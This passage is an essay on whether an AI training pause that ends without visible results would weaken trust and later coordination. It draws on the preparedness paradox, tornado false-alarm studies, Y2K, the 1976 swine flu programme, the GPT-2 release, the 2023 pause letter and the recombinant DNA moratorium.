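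Some evidence suggests that voters behave this way. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential voting across American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although each dollar spent on preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage. The economist Alex Tabarrok cites this work in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) and suggests that the same attitude influenced British pandemic planning. The UK's Covid inquiry found that planners had concentrated on dealing with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. That fits his explanation, but planners who had influenza in mind may have thought its spread couldn't be stopped.

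This asymmetry can harm later coordination even if nobody changes their mind about AI. A legislator who still thinks the danger is real may vote against a second pause because she remembers what happened to the sponsor of the first.

### The prevention paradox

A precaution that works removes the evidence that anyone needed it. This is called the preparedness paradox. It is also called the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists usually use that term for Geoffrey Rose's 1981 observation that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because they far outnumber people at high risk. Tabarrok calls the preparedness paradox the "prophet's paradox", in which the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. He asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg.

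His best example comes from a critic of his own paper on pandemics. The critic called the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer exaggerated because the predicted disaster did not happen. It didn't happen partly because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone. Yet the paradox did not prevent further cooperation on ozone. Governments tightened the Protocol in 1990 and 1992, and in 2016 extended it to a group of gases that warm the climate. It probably helped that scientists could measure both the ozone layer and the chemicals in the air, so governments did not have to rely on estimates of how many skin cancers had been prevented.

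A quiet outcome also doesn't prove that a precaution worked. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. An hour into the new year, the most serious failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. The people who had done the repairs took this as a sign of their success, while sceptics thought much of the money had been wasted. The sceptics had a point, because countries such as Italy and Russia had started late and done much less, yet also had few serious failures. Some repairs were surely necessary, but without the comparison between countries, nobody could have said much about which ones.

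Comparisons can also help people see that a precaution was worthwhile. *Local characterization of the COVID-19 response*, a study based on interviews in Lusaka, Zambia, found that some residents credited the lockdown there with containing a health disaster. One pointed to Italy, where the disease was killing many people, and said, "Soon it will be us." These residents believed the lockdown had prevented a disaster in Lusaka because they could see one happening elsewhere, though they were speaking while the threat was fresh and some may have changed their minds later.

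An AI pause may not offer such a comparison. If one company pauses and its rivals continue, the public can watch the rivals. An accident at one of them would make the pausing company look wise, and a year without accidents would make it look as though it had given up money for nothing. A pause by every frontier developer in the world has the best chance of preventing a catastrophe, but it also leaves the least evidence that it did so, because no developer would still be going ahead for comparison.

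### What "nothing to show" can mean

A pause can end quietly because researchers looked for danger and found none. The value of that result depends on the tests. If they would have caught nine out of ten dangerous models, a clean result is good news and a sound reason to resume. If they would have caught only two out of ten, it means very little, though a newspaper could report both results under the same headline. Either way, the result applies to the models tested and is much weaker evidence about those that companies will train next.

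A pause could also disappoint because researchers try to make AI safer and fail. Some opponents of pausing expect this, because they think safety researchers learn mainly by working with newer models. Such a failure would be a good reason to doubt that pausing helps, but the public would be wrong to conclude from it that there had been nothing to fear. If many capable people worked on controlling AI for six months and got nowhere, the problem is probably harder than they had hoped, and the next generation of models deserves more worry.

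A pause may also succeed in ways that outsiders cannot see. A company that uses the time to protect its model weights may prevent a theft that nobody hears about, and it can't describe its defences in detail without helping thieves. It may find a way to make a model produce dangerous information, fix the flaw, and keep the method secret to avoid helping attackers. Researchers may also make progress that they can publish but that only other researchers can appreciate.

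Even sympathetic readers may not take such progress on trust. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate…*, a fictional story on the forum LessWrong, depicts Anthropic stopping and five influential countries promptly signing a joint statement. One commenter found this jarring because the company in the story gives no evidence for its decision. The commenter wrote that if this happened in reality, they would think Anthropic was being irrational and feel ambivalent about the pause. This is only one person's reaction to a story, but LessWrong readers are more worried about AI than most people, and politicians unfamiliar with AI alignment would presumably need more persuading.

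### What loses credit

People who feel misled by a pause may stop believing that AI is dangerous, or they may keep believing it but stop trusting the people who called for the pause. They may also turn against pausing as a method, or against the institution that imposed it. These reactions can occur together, but they damage later coordination to different degrees.

During Covid, some people turned against a remedy without denying the threat. In *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, Joffe (2021) explains why he stopped supporting lockdowns. Joffe, who works in paediatric intensive care in Canada, thinks that early forecasts spread fear and groupthink. He cites later estimates that the disease killed a median of 0.23% of those it infected and that the high risk fell on people aged 70 and over. He criticises the forecasts and the lockdowns but doesn't claim that the virus was imaginary.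 Other researchers dispute his conclusions.

After an AI pause, someone could likewise still think AI is dangerous but consider halting training a waste of time. They might still support caps on computing power or outside audits. Later coordination would therefore still be possible without support for another pause, though losing that support would matter more if the danger grew so quickly that only a halt could help.

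Losing trust in the people who warned about AI does more harm when there are few of them. In 2026 the warnings come from over a thousand employees of frontier companies, several chief executives, and the campaigners and academics who had been making them for years. These groups compete and often disagree, so if one of them calls for a pause and it goes badly, the others can still warn credibly. If all of them had publicly demanded the pause, all their reputations would depend on its result.

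An institution that takes the blame may lose the means to act. After Covid, some American states restricted their health officers' powers without having to decide whether the next virus would be dangerous. A legislature angry about an AI pause could likewise remove a regulator's power to order another, and a company's investors could replace the executives who agreed to the pause. In the earlier model, these changes would lower *m*, the ability to carry out a pause, while the other kinds of damage mostly lower *w*, the willingness to do so.

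The worst outcome for later coordination is that people stop believing in the danger itself, because every kind of restraint depends on that belief. We can work out how much a pause with nothing to show ought to weaken it.

### How far belief should fall

Bayes' rule says how a reasonable person should change a belief when new evidence arrives. Let *R* mean that the danger from AI is real and serious, and let *Q* mean that the pause is quiet, with no disaster and no alarming discovery. After a quiet pause, the probability that the danger is real is

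*P*(*R* | *Q*) = *P*(*Q* | *R*) × *P*(*R*) / [*P*(*Q* | *R*) × *P*(*R*) + *P*(*Q* | not *R*) × *P*(not *R*)].

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the pause, a member of the public thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real. If it is not real, there is a 95% chance that the pause will pass with no sign of danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the pause's supporters said they were preparing for later systems. Then a quiet pause is likely even if they are right, say with a probability of 0.8. The person's belief that they are right falls slightly, from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.665), or about 26.5%.

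Now suppose that the public heard them say that current systems were about to cause a disaster. If that were true, a quiet pause would be unlikely, with a probability of, say, 0.2. The same six months then cut the person's belief in the danger by almost three-quarters, to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.665), or about 8%.

| What the public heard beforehand | Belief before | Belief after a quiet pause | Belief after a disaster or alarming discovery |
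|---|---|---|---|
| "We are preparing for later systems" | 30% | 26.5% | 63% |
| "Current systems are about to cause disaster" | 30% | 8% | 87% |

The two claims differ so much because people keep using existing models during a pause on training. If the warning was that those models were about to cause a disaster, stopping work on their successors would not prevent it, so six months without a disaster is fair evidence that the warning was wrong. If the warning was about models that nobody had built yet, and the pause kept anyone from building them, everyone should have expected six months without a disaster.

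As the last column of the table shows, a bold warning also gains more if something does go wrong. For someone who reasons in this way, the possible gains and losses cancel out exactly, so the average belief after the pause is still 30%. The reputational argument therefore needs something more than Bayes' rule. One possibility is that supporters know more than the public does and privately expect a quiet pause. In that case a bold warning is dishonest, and they should expect it to lower belief on average. Another is that politicians act only when belief is above some level. If that level is 20%, the modest claim keeps belief above it whatever happens, whereas the bold claim leaves belief below it whenever the pause is quiet, which by the person's own figures is 72.5% of the time. If the level is 70%, only the bold claim could reach it. This might tempt campaigners to exaggerate, but without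 an early disaster they could lose the public's attention for the next few years.

The loss can be larger if listeners also lose trust in the people who gave the warning. Suppose the same people warn years later of a much more dangerous model, and that a warning from people with a good reputation multiplies the odds of danger by five. A listener who put the chance of danger at 26.5% after the quiet pause would move to about 64%. A listener who put it at 8%, and who now gives their warnings so little weight that the odds rise by only half, would move to about 12%. This second listener would still oppose another pause, even if the danger were obvious to specialists by then.

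Most people do not calculate like this, and some will treat any uneventful pause as proof that the warnings were hysterical, whatever was claimed beforehand. But for people who pay attention to the original claim, its wording can matter more than anything that happens during the pause.

### Two accounts of the same pause

In the 2023 exchange with Byrnes, watermark described two stories that people could tell about the same pause. In one, people in AI safety were irrationally terrified of chatbots, forced everyone to stop, and unsurprisingly found nothing scary. In the other, their safety techniques needed time to catch up before later models became dangerous, and they used the pause for that. These stories are close to the two claims in the worked example. watermark thought the second was the realistic one, because alignment researchers weren't afraid that GPT-4 would take over the world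 and weren't telling people it would. watermark didn't expect anyone who was being fair to tell the first story.

watermark also expected the pause to have something to show. Alignment was a young field with a great many unexplored questions, they argued, and interpretability alone, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, could provide plenty of easy results. This may well have been right in 2023, although researchers have had more than three years since then to collect the easiest ones. But the people who decide on a second pause are mostly politicians, and a good interpretability paper is very hard for a politician to use. "We found the part of the network that represents deception" sounds either trivial or alarming to someone outside the field, and it does not tell them whether six months of lost work were worth it. "We can now stop this model from helping to make a weapon,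 and last spring we could not" would be much more useful in a hearing. Research that is excellent by the field's own standards may never produce a sentence of that kind. watermark's suggestion of saying in advance what would count as success would help, provided that outsiders can understand the criteria.

Their other reply was that concern about AI would survive a disappointing pause. They doubted that worries about risk would easily go away if models kept becoming more impressive, or that a pause to catch up on alignment would convince the world that AI can never be dangerous. This is a strong reply to the fear that people will permanently stop believing in the danger. It is a weaker reply to the fear that a disappointing pause would discredit pausing as a method, or the people who called for it. People frightened by a new model in 2028 may want something done about it and still say, "We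 tried a pause, and it was useless." A pause that works also slows the arrival of impressive models, so for a while there would be fewer of the advances that watermark expected to keep people worried.

Supporters of a pause also can't control which story people tell about it. Even if they are careful in every interview, headline writers can turn "we need time to prepare" into "scientists fear AI apocalypse". The companies that lost money will have good reason to prefer the story about irrational terror, and money to spread it. Byrnes hoped that wider use of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might change the habit of blaming those who overprepare. A market price from before the pause would be a record of what informed people had believed. If it had implied a 3% chance of a disaster that year, nobody could fairly say that a quiet year had proved the market wrong, though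 a hostile columnist could still leave the price out.

Supporters of a pause have little control over what others call a pause. In the comments on Grace's post, one opponent of pausing argued that the US government's limits on new releases in mid-2026, including its request to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6, already amounted to a pause. He predicted that it would produce nothing of value for AI safety. Those limits left companies free to keep developing their models. If his description caught on, people would count the failure of a hold on releases as evidence against a halt to development.

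## Whether warnings that seem unfulfilled lose their audience

The case against an uneventful pause depends on people listening less to the next warning when the last one seems to have been wrong. Weather researchers have tested this most directly, because American tornado forecasters have to risk being wrong so often. In about three out of four tornado warnings, no tornado touches down in the warned area at the stated time. The National Weather Service calls these false alarms, and it calls their share of all warnings the false-alarm ratio.

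### Tornado warnings

If false alarms make people careless, tornadoes should do more harm where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, an area whose false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) could expect 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. But they counted only casualties, so they couldn't tell whether the victims had ignored a warning.

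Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within a few weeks of 17 weather events and asked people what they had done, completing 804 interviews (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. They estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by almost 40%.

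The respondents didn't seem to know how many false alarms they had. Nearly two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the true ratio in most of the counties was above 50%. Their estimates also did not predict what they did. They may have picked up a habit of ignoring warnings without counting the false alarms. Or forecasters in some counties may warn about weaker storms, so residents look outside and see less reason to take shelter. The researchers completed interviews at only 11% of the sampled phone numbers and urged caution about the result.

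*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect. The researchers ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016 and matched the answers to county records. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by just under 1% for each percentage point in the ratio they perceived. This could be because people who take shelter unnecessarily remember it better than people who don't take shelter. Asked how they would respond after a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, although 44% said they would be more critical of them. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during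 a warning, and no more anger.

| Study | Evidence | Result where false alarms are more common |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Casualties of US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 telephone interviews, 2008–2010 | Less protective action |
| Lim and colleagues | Four online surveys in the Southeast, 2016 | No difference in protective action |

The studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Trainor and colleagues asked about an event a few weeks old, while Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of a past tornado. The southeastern counties also had similar false alarm ratios, averaging about 87%, and some 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been a false alarm. An effect is hard to detect when most people in the sample have had nearly the same experience. Demuth, Lazrus and Morss describe the evidence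 on tornadoes as mixed and note that it comes mainly from experiments and one-time surveys. One-time surveys cannot show whether a person becomes more or less careful after a false alarm.

An experiment avoids that problem, though it is less realistic. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, following advice that was sometimes wrong. PreventionWeb presents the result as the first evidence that false alarms make people ignore weather warnings, while Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment for finding that fewer false alarms made no significant difference. Both descriptions have some basis, because very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions but lowering the rate slightly did not help. Participants made better decisions, and followed the advice more often, when it included the probability of frost. For AI, this suggests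 that people would be more likely to keep listening after a quiet year if they had been told "we think there is a 10% chance" rather than "this is going to happen".

Warning less often to avoid false alarms can also mean missing more real dangers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. Between 2011 and 2015, the share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. AI researchers who stay quiet to protect their reputations face the same trade-off, and a missed AI catastrophe could be far worse than a missed tornado.

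Tornado research probably understates the danger to AI warnings in two respects. People in Oklahoma see real tornadoes often enough to know the threat exists, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Sheltering also takes a family only half an hour, whereas a pause could cost companies billions of dollars. On the other hand, these studies concern people who have heard many false alarms over several years. They don't show that a single false alarm does much harm, and a pause without visible results would be a single, very prominent false alarm.

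### Whether voters punish preparation

Politicians have more to lose than households do. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. They studied all 3,141 counties or their equivalents across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, comparing each county with itself over time to control for lasting differences such as how often a county floods.

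Such voting gives politicians poor incentives. By the study's estimates, a dollar of preparedness saved about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle, yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters behave this way. Relief is paid to particular people soon after a disaster that was in the news, while a stronger flood wall may not prevent any damage until the president who funded it has left office, and even then the prevention paradox applies.

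However, the study found that voters failed to reward preparation, not that they punished it. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was slightly negative but too small to distinguish from zero. Federal spending on preparedness was also very low, never exceeding $4 per person in the three years before any of these elections, so few voters could have resented it. A pause that visibly hurt people's savings or jobs might provoke a stronger reaction.

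Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention still had more support after respondents read arguments for relief, and respondents preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. People sometimes give researchers the answer that sounds responsible, but ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures.

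The two findings are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear that anyone has done it. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If that is right, a politician who supported an AI pause could limit the damage by telling voters what the pause was for and what it produced. But floods and epidemics are familiar, so these surveys are weak evidence of how voters would judge precautions against something many of them have never seen and some consider imaginary.

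### The Year 2000 repairs

The repairs to computers before the year 2000 were a much larger precaution than any in these studies. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent roughly $100 billion on them. Staff corrected old programs and tested systems by setting their clocks forward. Governments shared information through an international centre backed by the United Nations. Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado over the New Year so that a computer fault would not make either side think the other had launched missiles.

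A few serious Y2K faults got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But there was no general breakdown, and "Y2K" soon came to mean a technological panic. Critics of AI warnings still use it that way.

Y2K's bad reputation seems to have done little harm to later precautions. *The Surprising Legacy of Y2K*, by American RadioWorks, reported that backup systems and emergency plans made for Y2K helped New York's transport, telephone and financial systems keep working after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Programmers have also spent years preparing for a similar fault in 2038, when some older systems will run out of room to count seconds. The military cooperation was followed by an agreement in June 2000 between the American and Russian presidents to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing data on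 missile launches, but disputes over tax and liability held it up and it never opened. I know of no sign that embarrassment about Y2K was to blame.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because everyone knew when the Y2K danger would arrive, programmers knew how to fix it, and nobody needed to ask the public for another effort on that scale a few years later. The repairs also left organizations with newer software. Companies resented the bill, but no law had stopped them from selling their main product.

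### The swine flu programme of 1976

The American swine flu programme, a mass vaccination against a pandemic that never came, was closer to the outcome that opponents of an early AI pause fear. President Gerald Ford announced it in March 1976, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers against lawsuits, so Congress made the federal government liable instead. Vaccination began on 1 October, and officials suspended it in mid-December. Later studies estimated about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated.

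The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) criticised officials for being too confident in weak evidence and for deciding in one step both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, but it did not conclude that they should have ignored the virus. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited to see whether the disease spread. Officials had also not settled in advance what evidence would make them change course.

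Public health kept at least some of its audience. In April 1977, four months after the suspension, Califano launched a drive to vaccinate 90% of American children against diseases such as measles and polio, and by late 1979 it had roughly reached that target. When a new swine flu spread around the world in 2009, the US government again bought vaccine for the whole country. This time it decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it, and it watched closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome. About a quarter of Americans were vaccinated, a modest share for a pandemic that had actually arrived. Memories of 1976 may have put some people off, but many others either thought the disease was mild or had to wait for supplies.

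The programme ruined careers, and lawsuits over it continued for years, but the government still attempted the same kind of precaution again. Officials had better methods the second time, partly because someone had investigated the first failure in detail. The 33-year gap probably also helped, because it gave a new generation of officials time to take over. There may be less time between one AI pause and the next.

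### GPT-2 and the first AI warning to look silly

OpenAI raised what appeared to be a false alarm in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several convincing paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

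Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI, GPT-2, that was too dangerous to release. Many researchers thought the company was seeking publicity or preventing others from checking its work, and two graduate students published their own replica in August, before OpenAI released the original. GPT-2 now looks harmless, and people still bring it up to mock later warnings. But OpenAI had described the delayed release more modestly, as an experiment in responsible publication, so this is an early example of the public hearing a careful claim without its qualifications.

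The mockery of GPT-2's delayed release did not stop companies from withholding models. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its much more capable successor, only through a service it could monitor, and Google kept its image generator Imagen private in 2022, citing the risk of misuse. Both companies also had commercial reasons not to give their models away. Delaying a release costs a company little and may even attract customers. The GPT-2 case therefore shows that a company can withstand ridicule, but not whether companies would agree to a second costly pause after the first one had embarrassed them.

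### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument about reputation. The letter, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which had been released eight days earlier, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would enforce through audits. The letter stated that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

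Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Not all of them expected a pause. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who signed, told AIM for *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that six months was neither realistic nor sufficient, and that the proposal was meant to start a discussion. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, signed because he wanted democratic control over a technology that a few large companies governed. When Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023), many were more concerned about reckless competition than about human extinction.

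Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues said that the letter spread hype about imaginary future minds while ignoring the harm that AI companies were already doing. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, both prominent AI researchers, argued in a public discussion that a pause was a bad idea. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Some people who shared its aims worried that a demand the labs were sure to refuse would waste credibility and turn developers against AI safety. The letter's reception also suffered because the published list of signatories at first included people who had never signed, such as LeCun.

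No lab announced a pause in response. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he didn't present this as compliance. Musk launched a rival AI company, xAI, in July. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told AIM that stopping would only have let a lab's less careful competitors get ahead, and that someone needed to build a "pause button" that did not depend on goodwill.

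The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, gave it some credit in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* for the hearings, draft bills and United Nations advisory body that had followed. He was also mildly sorry that he had signed, because people had accused him of hyping AI and had taken the letter for a ban on all AI research. He drew this criticism even though nobody acted on the letter. In October 2025 he still signed a much stronger demand from the same institute, for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it was safe. More than 100,000 people signed it.

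### What happened to public and expert concern

If the letter had made people take warnings about AI less seriously, surveys should show them becoming less worried. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who said they were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023, five months after the letter, and was still 51% a year later and 50% in June 2025.

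Another series of surveys, by Gallup and Bentley University, moved the other way for a time. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. Most of those who changed their minds seem to have decided that it did equal amounts of harm and good. They may have done so because they had used ChatGPT for a year and found it helpful, without thinking about the letter at all.

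Opinion on slowing AI down is harder to track, because pollsters have asked about it in different ways. In July 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The 72% and 64% figures aren't directly comparable, since people can think a technology is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it. But both polls, taken more than three years and several generations of models apart, found a clear majority uneasy about the pace.

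AI researchers' support for safety research also held up, at least in the short run. In surveys led by Katja Grace, 69% of researchers in 2022 and 70% in late 2023 wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. Support for slowing down was much weaker. In the 2023 survey, about a third thought slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and slightly more preferred faster progress. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had signed a statement on pacing AI, which suggests that the 2023 letter had not made the subject embarrassing inside the labs.

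### Why the 2023 letter is a weak test

The letter tests one part of the reputational argument. It asked companies not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4, they built many such models, and no catastrophe followed in the next two years. Anyone who had read it as a prediction of immediate disaster had good reason to become more sceptical. The Pew figures suggest that few people became more sceptical, or that other worries replaced the ones they lost. The letter gave no date for any disaster, so it was never clearly proved wrong.

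It is not a test of resentment, though, because no company lost a month of training, no investor lost money, and no politician had to defend a vote for it.

Later events also kept AI in the news for reasons unrelated to the letter. In 2025 parents in California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their teenage son, who had confided in ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into other organisations. The models also improved quickly. Concern might have faded if AI had stalled in 2023, and it might fade after a pause that worked. Even the rise in the Pew series is hard to attribute to any one cause, since ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks at the time of the December 2022 survey, and several prominent researchers issued their own warnings the following spring.

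National polls may also measure the wrong audience, since people who warn about AI can keep the public's attention and still lose the government's. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said in late 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because new systems kept appearing without ending the world. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety, and the next month Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Public concern had hardly changed. An election and competition with China explain the government's shift better than disappointment with a two-year-old letter does.

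## What earlier moratoria did to later agreements

The 2023 letter did not stop anyone's work, but scientists and governments have halted other kinds of dangerous work, and some of those moratoria happened long enough ago that we can see which agreements followed.

Four of the five cases here come from biology, and the fifth is nuclear testing. In recombinant DNA research, scientists join genes from different organisms. Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities. Some experiments with H5N1 bird flu were an early and alarming example. Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person could pass on to their children.

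| Moratorium | Stated aim | Who had to stop | How long | What it produced | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Assess hazards before doing certain experiments | Biologists everywhere, voluntarily | About seven months | The Asilomar conference and draft safety rules | Scientists voted to resume with safeguards | US guidelines in 1976 and similar rules abroad |
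| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Allow time to negotiate a permanent ban | The US, UK and Soviet Union, by parallel pledges | Nearly three years | Long talks but no treaty | The Soviet Union resumed testing | A partial ban in 1963 |
| H5N1 transmission research, 2012–13 | Explain the work and let governments review their rules | Leading flu researchers, voluntarily | A year, instead of the planned 60 days | Policy reviews in several countries | The researchers said their aims had been met | A US framework for funding such work |
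| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Weigh risks and benefits and adopt a policy | Researchers with federal money | Just over three years | A risk assessment and a review framework | Officials adopted the framework | Three reviews by 2024, then a new suspension in 2025 |
| Heritable genome editing, calls in 2015 and 2019 | Prevent births until the method was safe and society had agreed | Nobody formally | No agreed period | Statements by scientists and academies | It never formally began | Births in 2018, then stricter Chinese law and WHO guidance |

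### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment that would put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and another scientist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and shelved that part of the work. By 1973 a new enzyme had made it easy to join DNA from almost any two organisms. Worried researchers at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy gave the job to Berg.

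In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Donald Fredrickson later ran the NIH and had to turn these ideas into policy. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and says that everyone observed it.

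About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 and argued for three days about which experiments were dangerous and how to contain them. The biologist Sydney Brenner suggested a second safeguard, using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning nearly everyone agreed that work should resume "with appropriate safeguards". Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium seven months earlier. The new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them as laboratories gained experience, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

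The moratorium probably made the Asilomar agreement come sooner, though the NIH might well have written guidelines without it. Berg's committee had asked for the halt, the meeting and the NIH committee in a single document, so the same worry lay behind all three. The halt added pressure to agree because the scientists negotiating at Asilomar had experiments waiting. They also feared that outsiders would write the rules if they failed. On the third evening, a law professor frightened many of them by describing how courts might treat a laboratory that made someone ill. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the organisers did not expect a consensus until the very end.

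Relaxing the agreement was harder than reaching it. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the 1976 guidelines lacked a clear procedure for revising them, so proposals to relax a rule could look like attempts to break it. The NIH made no substantial changes until the end of 1978. Walters thinks Asilomar and the guidelines together set the research back by two or three years at most.

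### Whether finding little danger discredited the scientists

The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments is the best available test of what happens after a pause when the feared harm doesn't appear. People who said in 1974 that the risk was negligible were right. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health.

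Berg nevertheless thinks the moratorium earned scientists the public's trust, because the people raising the alarm were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments. He is judging his own conduct, but later events support him. Neither the scientists nor the NIH committee lost their standing when the original danger proved imaginary. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his work on DNA, and decades later he was among the scientists who called for restraint in editing human embryos. David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, chaired the first international summit on the subject in 2015. The NIH committee began reviewing proposals for human gene therapy in the 1980s.

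In the short run the moratorium made many people more afraid, the opposite of the effect of crying wolf. Outsiders could reasonably conclude that if the experts were frightened enough to stop, there was something to fear. In July 1976, just after the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, declared its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The council lifted the ban the following February, after a panel of mostly non-scientists studied the question and recommended extra safeguards. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to control the research, but none passed. Fredrickson later estimated that between 1976 and 1978 he spent at least half his time as NIH director on recombinant DNA.

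Some of those who had called for the moratorium came to regret it. Watson called it "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of", according to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine. By 1977 the controversy had left Berg with hardly any time for research. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing the NIH committee they had asked for. They still believed in some caution, but thought the rules should change because the evidence had changed.

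Berg's committee had also warned only of "potential" hazards and said that nobody could yet estimate them. Grace points out that the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think danger was likely, so they could be right to take precautions even if they expected to find nothing. Fredrickson goes further and argues that nobody should cite the later lack of accidents when judging what the scientists did in 1975. Few critics follow that rule, but they had much less to mock because the committee's warning was modest.

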